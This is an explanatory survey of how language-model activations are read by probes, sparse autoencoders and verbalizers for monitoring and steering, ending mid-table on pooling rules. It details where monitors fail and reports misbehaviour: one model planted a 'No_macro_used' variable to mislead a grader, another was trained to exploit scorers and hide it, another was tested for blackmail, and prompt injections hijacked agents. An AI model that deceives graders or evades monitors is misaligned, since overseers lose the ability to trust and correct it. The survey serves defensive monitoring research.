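# Internal Representations of Language Models as an Interface for Monitoring and Control During Generation

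## How activations are read and changed

Before a language model produces each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation monitoring uses these numbers to detect something about a conversation, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether an answer is deceptive. Activation steering alters them while the model is running to change the text it produces. Neither technique changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Both depend on how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes information from one stage of its computation to the next.

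### The residual stream

A transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

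Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the layers in terms that later researchers took over. For every token the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, several of them in parallel, which take information from the streams of earlier tokens and write it into the current one. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the stream:

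stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that the layers so far have added.

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a vector added by an outside program also carries forward to later layers. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would produce exactly the same text. Researchers therefore look for concepts such as deception in directions, which are particular mixtures of many coordinates, and don't expect to find them in a single coordinate. The space to search is large, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues.

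An activation here is the vector at one layer for one token. Most work takes it from the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in Qwen3, a family of open models, and some methods use single attention heads. Researchers also choose which layer to read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes monitors for Google's own model, uses one layer from the middle of the network.

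### Probes and their errors

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for some property. To train one, a researcher collects texts with the property and texts without it, runs them through the target model (the model being monitored), and saves the activations. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each coordinate of the activation by a weight and add up the results, which amounts to measuring how far the activation lies along a chosen direction.

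One of two common ways to find that direction is the difference-of-means method, which subtracts the average activation without the behaviour from the average activation with it. It works best on matched pairs, because whatever the two members share cancels out. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built such pairs for deception from 306 true statements. Each statement appears once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one, with its last five words removed so that it could still end truly or falsely. The probe reads only the words of the statement, which are identical in both versions, because the word "deceptive" in the instruction would reveal the answer.

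Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that their average is (0, 0) without the behaviour and (2, 1) with it. The direction is then (2, 1), and the score of any activation is twice its first coordinate plus its second. The two averages score 0 and 5. The point halfway between them, (1, 0.5), scores 2.5, which is a natural threshold. A new activation at (1, 1) scores 3, so the probe flags it.

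Logistic regression, the other method, starts from the same labelled examples but searches for the weights that best separate them. It passes the weighted sum through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights until examples with the behaviour come out near 1 and the rest near 0. Unlike the difference of means, it accounts for how widely the examples scatter. Suppose both groups in the example form bell-shaped clouds, with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. With plenty of data and equally many examples of each kind, logistic regression then gives a direction proportional to (2, 0.25), where the second coordinate has little weight because it is noisier. An activation at (0.5, 2) scores 3 on the difference of means, above the threshold of 2.5, but 1.5 on the logistic regression direction, below the midpoint of 2.125, so only the difference-of-means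 probe flags it.

A text has many tokens and therefore many activations, so a probe also needs a pooling rule that turns them into one score. Bajwa and Poesio compare three rules: using the last token alone, averaging over all tokens, and learning which tokens to weight most. With any of these rules, a probe adds little computation. The target model has already computed the activations to write its answer, as Kramár and colleagues point out, so the only extra work is running the probe. A text monitor, which judges the visible text and is often a second language model, has to process the whole conversation again.

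A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

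Suppose two harmful cases score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0.5. The harmful case scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 2.5, the monitor raises no false alarms but misses half the harmful cases. With a threshold of 0.75, it catches every harmful case but also flags half the harmless ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes but doesn't show how often a monitor with a given threshold will make each kind of error.

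### Steering, and features as an alternative to labels

Steering adds a vector to the activations during generation, usually a multiple of a probe's direction. In the two-coordinate example, subtracting half that direction, (1, 0.5), from the flagged activation (1, 1) leaves (0, 0.5), which scores 0.5, well under the threshold.

Moving an activation against a linear probe's direction always lowers the probe's score, whatever that direction represents. Whether the text changes depends on how the later layers use the part of the activation that moved. A deception probe needs only a correlation, so its direction may track something that tends to accompany deception in the training examples but has no effect on whether the model deceives. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) warned that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it. The direction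 that best detects a behaviour is not always the best one for steering it.

The size of the shift also matters. Bajwa and Poesio make different directions comparable by scaling each one so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average with it. They then try coefficients from −2 to 2. A drawback of a constant shift is that it moves every activation by the same amount, even when no change is needed. For example, subtracting (1, 0.5) from a harmless activation at (0, 0) moves it to (−1, −0.5), farther from both averages than it was.

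Zou and colleagues describe an operation, projection, that avoids this. It removes only the part of an activation that lies along the direction, so it leaves (0, 0) unchanged and moves (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.4), which scores 0. They also describe a conditional operation, which pushes an activation further toward whichever end of the direction it already leans toward. A controller extends the idea of making the change depend on the activation. It is a rule that uses a probe's score or other internal features to choose whether and how to intervene.

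Probes require someone to decide in advance what to look for and to label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of directions, called features. The motive is a hypothesis known as superposition, on which a model represents many more concepts than its stream has dimensions and fits them in by giving them overlapping directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths c, and a decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions to rebuild x:

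c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the rows of the matrix M are the feature directions. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero. Instead, He and colleagues penalise the number of active features directly. Their dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models they study, have roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target average of 80 or 160 active at a time.

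Some of the resulting features are easy to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds to apostrophes, and removing it from the stream mainly made the model worse at predicting the "s" that often comes next. They could also edit an activation by replacing the strengths of chosen features with those from another sentence, leaving the other features unchanged.

He and colleagues ran a single refused request through an autoencoder, kept the features that were often and strongly active on the words of the refusal, and used them to push Qwen3 models towards refusing. They wanted the models to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and they measured refusal by counting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The test is therefore evidence that such features influence behaviour, but not that they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Autoencoders also lose information.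 When He and colleagues replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions got worse, more so for attention outputs than for the residual stream.

### Reading the prompt and reading the answer

A model processes the whole prompt before writing anything. A probe can score the activations from this stage, and the operator can block the request before the model starts to answer. Kramár and colleagues study only this kind of monitoring and leave probes on the model's output to future work. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tests whether probes keep working after the model changes, reading only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Probes on the prompt are well suited to detecting properties of the request, such as whether it seeks help with an attack. They can also help predict what the model is about to do,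 but they cannot confirm it because the output does not exist yet.

During generation, each new token brings a new activation, and the monitor has to judge an incomplete answer. To read something the model does, such as being honest, Zou and colleagues collect activations from every token of the response, reasoning that the model must engage in it at each token. Monitoring the response can catch a deceptive answer to an innocent question. But the user may have seen part of the answer before the monitor raises an alarm, and each additional token checked is another chance for a false alarm.

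Results for one kind of reading may not hold for the other. Duan also tested probes on responses and found that after an update they lost about as much accuracy as the probes on prompts, or more.

Agents complicate the division because they keep receiving new input after generation has begun. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a web browser or a mail program. Some of its input may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or a message. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) distinguishes an agent's exposure to such an instruction from its commitment, which is going on to act on it. A probe that has learned only to recognise planted instructions will flag agents that read them but continue with their proper work. For agents that do go on to act unsafely, the study also measures lead time, which is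 how long before the unsafe action a monitor gives its warning. It measures lead time separately for each monitor because some monitors' scores are available earlier than others.

### Where the methods came from

Linear probes began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer of existing image models. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, since the probes take readings without influencing the model. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. The later layers put information about the picture into a form that a linear classifier could use, but they could not add any, since each layer computes its output from the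 one before.

The idea of using activations as an interface for control appeared in 2020 in *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces*, by Brown, Wingate and colleagues. The paper draws an analogy to application programming interfaces, which let one program control another without rewriting it. The researchers trained a second network to read activations from two layers of GPT-2 and compute changes to add back in. One classifier, trained on activations, gave the second network feedback on whether it was producing the wanted content, and another penalised activations that looked unnatural. In one test, a target word appeared in 47.6% of the controlled outputs, compared with 0.2% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the purpose and none for the unmodified model.

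Simpler tools followed in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes at every generated token. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Later that year, Zou and colleagues named the field representation engineering and divided it into reading and control. They typically needed only 5 to 128 example texts to find a usable direction, often without labels.

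### What an effective interface requires

A probe needs much more than a high AUROC on examples like its training data to be a working safeguard. For activations to be an effective interface, the signal must provide information that the text does not, stay accurate on new tasks, support a threshold for usable alarms, change behaviour as intended when someone acts on it, and still work after a change of model. A system that only raises alarms does not need to steer, and one that steers every answer by a fixed amount does not need a threshold, but both must meet the other conditions.

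A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text it has received and written, which complicates the comparison between probes and text monitors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) expresses this formally. If Y is the behaviour to predict, A the activations and O everything the model has processed, then I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that A adds no information about Y once O is known. Anyone with the full text, the weights and unlimited computing power could reproduce the activations. A probe can still help in practice, because it may use little compute to pick up information that a real text monitor fails to extract.

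Monitors may benefit only modestly from reading a model's internal state during the original run, rather than as the model processes an altered transcript of it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors trained on the state from the run in which a behaviour occurred with monitors trained on the state of the same model as it processed a paraphrased, reformatted or reintroduced version of the transcript. The monitors trained on the original state ranked cases better, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the strongest alternative. The tasks had one-token answers and no written reasoning. The case for using activations could become stronger if future models write less informative reasoning, or none.

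To stay accurate on new tasks, a probe must work despite distribution shift, a difference between the examples it was trained on and those it is used on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained to detect help with cyberattacks in short prompts failed to generalise to long ones, although the target was the same.

The condition about alarms is separate from both. In one of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand and so considers the test too small to judge the monitor, but it does show that a probe can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm.

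An intervention can score well without changing behaviour "as intended". A model can get a perfect truthfulness score by answering every question with "I have no comment", and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. Evaluating an intervention therefore requires measuring both the behaviour it targets and everything it was supposed to leave unchanged.

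Finally, operators may quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, or fine-tune it on new data. A text monitor can usually work as before, but a probe depends on how one version of the model represents information internally. Duan froze probes for two small open models and tested them after such updates. Quantization caused a large drop in performance, defined as a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC, in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%.

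## Deciding whether activations tell more than the text

Before building a probe, a developer should ask what it would catch that a text monitor would miss. A text monitor with the full text, the weights and unlimited computation would miss nothing. Real monitors have less to work with, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they often lose little as a result. The loss seems to grow when a behaviour depends on something stored in the weights.

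### What the information argument leaves open

Gao's result is that I(Y; A | O) = 0, and a similar result holds for errors. The model's weights define a fixed function f from the processed text O to the activations. A probe that applies a rule h to the activations computes h(f(O)), which is also a rule about the text. The best possible text monitor therefore makes no more errors than the best possible probe.

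That ideal monitor contains a copy of the target model. An ordinary monitor, such as a second language model reading the transcript, does not, so it cannot determine some facts about the target. Suppose the target model must answer A or B and writes "A". The transcript looks the same whether the model gave "A" a probability of 51% or 99%, although a small change to the prompt could easily reverse the answer at 51% and probably not at 99%. Without the weights, the monitor has to guess this probability instead of recomputing it.

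A probe can also be useful where a text monitor could in theory do as well. It takes little compute to run, can give an early warning, and may need fewer training examples than a text classifier because the target model has already partly extracted the property. In other cases, the text monitor receives less text than the model did, perhaps because the operator withholds a confidential system prompt or cuts long documents. Gao asks for separate evidence for each kind of advantage. A claim about training examples or compute needs a comparison at several amounts of data or at equal resources. Researchers who withhold part of the context from the text monitor must say so, since the missing text could explain the probe's entire advantage.

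A probe that predicts a behaviour on new examples shows that a classifier can read the behaviour from the activations, which Gao calls representation accessibility. To show that activations improve on the text, the probe has to beat a competitive text monitor that sees the same history up to the same moment. Without that comparison, even a probe with a very high AUROC might do no better than someone reading the transcript.

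### Replaying the conversation

Oldfield and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied only the run that the monitor reads. Their first task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and used forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The model answered A or B without written reasoning, once after a neutral prompt and once after the user had hinted at an answer. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, so agreement with the hint could not help the monitor tell them apart. The monitor had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway.

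In the second task, an agent decided whether to accept a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The material it retrieved contained a prompt injection, a note claiming that a human reviewer had already approved the change and telling the agent to accept it. The monitor had to identify which of the accepted requests the agent would have rejected without the note.

The monitors were more powerful than a linear probe. Each was a small set of LoRA weights added to the target model and switched on only after the conversation had ended. The researchers then asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether its answer would have changed without the hint, and trained the added weights to answer correctly. These weights could not change the conversation, but they could use the stored results from every layer at every token.

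To check that such a monitor can detect something absent from the text, the researchers inserted a random vector, with either a positive or negative sign, into the residual stream of Qwen3-14B. The transcript contained no information about the sign, but the trained monitors could identify it. The information argument does not apply here, because an outside intervention made the activations depend on something other than the text.

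For the main experiment, Oldfield and colleagues produced three altered versions of each conversation:

- **Paraphrased:** another language model reworded the post. In the agent task, the retrieved material also changed format.
- **Serialized:** the words stayed the same, but the whole conversation became a single user message with tags marking who had said what.
- **System prompted:** words and turns stayed the same, after an added opening instruction that described the conversation as a replay.

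They trained and tested a separate monitor on each version, always to predict what had happened in the original run. They also compared the monitors with two methods that need no training. One asks the model whether its answer would have changed. The other uses the answer margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run. The theory is that a model that barely preferred the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. On the sycophancy task, the mean AUROCs over five training runs were as follows.

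| What the prediction uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased run | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, serialized run | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system-prompted run | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
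| Gain of original run over strongest control | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

At the largest gain, 0.014 for Qwen3-32B, the monitor misorders about 3 in 100 pairs of cases instead of about 4. The 95% intervals for the gain over the strongest control lie above zero for every model except Gemma-4-12B. These intervals may be too narrow because the five runs reshuffle the same pool of examples and so overlap.

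The exact wording mattered much more than the exact run. Paraphrasing lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 from the original, five to fifteen times the drop from the best verbatim replay. This makes sense because the label describes how the model responds to one particular wording, and the model may respond differently to another.

The answer margin, a single number that does not appear in the transcript, beat the paraphrased monitor on all four models. But it was unreliable on the prompt-injection task. For Qwen3-14B it scored 0.56, against 0.94 for the monitor on the original run. For Gemma-4-12B it scored 0.82 against 0.80, a difference within the noise. The original run's gain over the strongest control was again about 0.01 for both models. The researchers could not use the two larger models here because they accepted or rejected nearly all the pull requests.

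The original run helped more in sycophancy cases where the paraphrase changed the label. This happened in 13% to 17% of the test examples, because without a hint the model answered the two wordings differently. Every method did worse on these cases, and the answer margin scored up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor on the original run still had the highest mean for all four models, often with a larger lead than usual. Each group of these cases contains fewer than 200 examples, so the size of that lead is uncertain, but one would expect a lead in cases that depend on fine details of the wording.

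The "original run" was itself a replay, in which the researchers fed the recorded tokens through the model again in exactly the same form. In a check on Qwen3-14B, using this replay instead of the live computation made almost no difference. An operator who keeps the transcript and the weights can therefore run such a monitor later and lose little except the early warning.

All three controls read the target model's activations as it processes nearly the same conversation, so none of them is a text monitor. The experiment measures the value of the exact context, but not how well a monitor would do without the target's weights.

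### Readers without the target's weights

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it compared a probe trained on the model's own activations at the end of the question with probes trained on other models' activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. Probes on another language model did about as well for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics.

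The outside probe may score well without detecting anything about Llama, a possible flaw in the result that the researchers went on to examine. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that reads Gemma's activations can learn to predict when Gemma will be right, and those predictions may also hold for Llama because it is usually right on the same questions.

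Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They did not retrain the probes on those questions, because an outside probe could then have predicted whether the other model would succeed and reversed that prediction. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics questions, they still had no advantage. All the probes were less accurate on these questions than on the full sets.

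The advantage on factual questions appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving a memory. Whether a model has memorised a fact depends on its weights, so nobody can tell from the question alone, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem is probably easier for any competent reader to see. Activations added almost nothing on average over ordinary questions but helped where the target model differed from the models one might use to judge it, and both results are relevant to choosing a monitor.

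### Putting activations into words

Activation verbalizers are language models that take an activation from the target model as input and describe it, or answer questions about it, in ordinary language. They are meant to work without the labelled examples that a probe needs, but their answers may come from what they learned in training rather than from the activation.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on factual questions, such as what currency is used in a country mentioned in the prompt. For comparison, they gave the same language model the prompt and the question as text, without activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better verbalizer and the text-only version both averaged 64% accuracy. On Ministral-8B, the text-only version scored higher, 68% to 61%.

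These questions can be answered without information from inside the target model, so the researchers designed some that require it. They invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. Given the target's activations, both verbalizers scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The researchers then trained the verbalizers, but not the target, on invented facts. Given activations from this target, the verbalizers still gave the "right" answers 12% to 50% of the time. This failure is specific to verbalizers because a linear probe has no such store of knowledge, though a probe can still learn shortcuts from its training examples.

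Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check on what a verbalizer writes. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

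loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. In its method, a description counts as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it.

Neither copy can do its job at first, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They then trained the two jointly, using ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer, which made descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely. An extra penalty helped keep the text readable. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means that it is perfect.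 Training on the summaries alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward true statements, and the two copies could in theory develop a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

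### Suspicions that a model does not write down

The most important use that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report is detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A test is misleading if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

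The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each one. They flagged a transcript as showing awareness of testing if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its written text. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

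There is no independent record of what the model suspected, so the researchers checked their measure of its awareness of being tested in three ways. First, they compared evaluations with real use and found more awareness in the evaluations. Second, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. In all six evaluations where they tried both directions, measured awareness rose when they steered towards the idea and fell when they steered away. Third, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in each, although several of the differences were within the noise.

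These checks give better evidence that the measure moves in the right direction than that it captures something the text doesn't show. Comparing evaluations with real use, or rewriting a prompt, changes the model's input, and a separate language model might also detect that one prompt looks more like a test than another. Steering avoids that problem, but it adds the idea of a test to the activations, so it shows that the verbalizer can report the idea when it is present, not that the idea was there without steering. The researchers acknowledge that asking the model a follow-up question might also work, but they prefer their method because a follow-up question lets the model draw new inferences from the whole conversation and relies on an honest answer.

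A toy experiment provides a different kind of evidence. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. So the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

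The descriptions also contain many false statements. When the researchers checked claims about the input text, where the truth is known, they found that the verbalizer often made up specific details, and that this did not become less frequent during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that did not. Describing each activation also requires generating about 500 tokens of text, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A method like this is better suited to investigating a few suspicious conversations than to monitoring all of them.

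### A direct test against the transcript

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a large set of naturally occurring behaviours to test whether the descriptions improve on a careful reading of the text, which the evaluation-awareness study did not test. They ran open models on prompts taken mostly from real user conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for unexpected responses and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named a and b.

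The researchers used these experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. False claims were plausible guesses whose edits shifted it by at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,294 claims about Gemma, either from the transcript alone or with the help of one tool for reading activations.

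| Information available to Opus 4.8 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| Transcript and activation oracle (a verbalizer that answers questions) | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |

None of the tools helped, even with more tool calls and more tokens per call. The result was similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. When GPT-5.5 replaced Opus, it did no better with the tools than without them. Gemini-3.1-Pro did much worse with the natural language autoencoder, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

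The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but a grader found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, but Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. It had leaned towards the right answer when it saw only the transcript.

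The test favours the transcript in one respect, because the researchers established every cause by editing a prompt, which left it in the text for a reader to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose behaviour had a cause that ordinary prompts do not reveal. Earlier researchers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two situations differ because narrow fine-tuning leaves conspicuous concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator only needs to notice what is out of place.

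Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that verbalizers are of much use for suggesting explanations of particular behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used descriptions of activations to work out, for example, why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the causes. For every behaviour, both models included the reported cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Coming up with the right explanation may therefore be easier than telling it from the wrong ones, the ability measured by the test with 1,294 claims.

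### When written reasoning is not enough

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a text monitor that reads this reasoning has a large advantage over one that reads only the answer. Oldfield and colleagues describe monitoring this reasoning as reasonably effective against certain behaviours in current models, but fragile. The written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer, and future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

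During the pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined a training transcript in which the model was told not to use macros (reusable shortcuts in code). It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations referred to the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model mentioned nowhere in its text. Karvonen and colleagues applied their procedure to reasoning models and likewise found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

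But when the written reasoning leaves something out, a tool for reading activations may not recover it. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their comparison on a reasoning model, and again no tool improved on the transcript. In the blackmail test, the model's written text revealed its suspicions more often than the descriptions of its activations did, apparently because the descriptions covered only 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand and could easily miss the relevant passage. Even for tokens next to an open statement of suspicion, the descriptions often showed no sign of it.

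The sycophancy task, with reasoning switched off, gives some idea of what a monitor could do if models stopped writing down their reasoning. Asking the model directly gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80, while a trained monitor reached 0.96 to 0.98. But the monitor was trained on thousands of examples, which the researchers could label by rerunning each prompt without the hint and checking whether the answer changed. They couldn't get labels from a similar edit to the prompt for a behaviour such as concealing a long-term goal.

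## Choosing a probe's architecture for live traffic

A probe that catches no more than a text monitor can still be worth running if it costs much less. The saving matters most on live traffic, where a monitor checks every conversation and nearly all of them are harmless. Live inputs also range from one-line questions to prompts containing whole code repositories. A linear probe scores one token at a time, so whether it works across this range of lengths depends largely on the pooling rule that combines the scores.

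### Five pooling rules

Suppose a text has n tokens, with activations x₁ to xₙ. A linear probe with weights w gives token j the weighted sum zⱼ = w·xⱼ as its score. Mean pooling averages these scores:

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

An exponential moving average (EMA) is a running average in which the influence of older tokens fades. The score for the whole text is the highest value that the average reaches:

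E₀ = 0, Eⱼ = αzⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁

score = max(E₁, …, Eₙ)

Kramár and colleagues test all five rules on Gemini. They take this one from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, and set α to 0.5, so the newest token gets half the weight in the average, the token before it a quarter, and so on.

Attention pooling learns from the activations themselves which tokens to weight most. In the Gemini version, a small neural network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, each with two learned vectors. The product q·yⱼ determines how much weight token j gets, and v·yⱼ is the token's score. Each head takes a weighted average over the text, and the probe adds up the heads:

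score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

MultiMax, a rule that Kramár and colleagues designed for long inputs, drops the weights and keeps only each head's highest-scoring token:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Rolling-window attention is a compromise between the two. It takes the attention-weighted average within a short window, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest result. For one head and a window of k tokens ending at token t:

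Aₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), with both sums running from j = t − k + 1 to t

score = maxₜ Aₜ

The Gemini probes use windows of 10 tokens and, by default, 10 heads. Software can update their scores as each token arrives, without reprocessing the earlier text.

### Diluted attacks and stray peaks

An example with made-up scores shows how the rules differ. Every harmless token scores −1, an attack contains ten consecutive tokens scoring 4, and the probe flags any text scoring above 1. In this example, attention pooling gives high-scoring tokens about 148 times the weight of the others, which corresponds to a difference of 5 in q·y. The last column shows a harmless text in which one token happens to score 6 instead of −1.

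| Pooling rule | Attack in 20 tokens | Attack in 1,000 tokens | Attack in 100,000 tokens | Harmless text of 1,000 tokens with one peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
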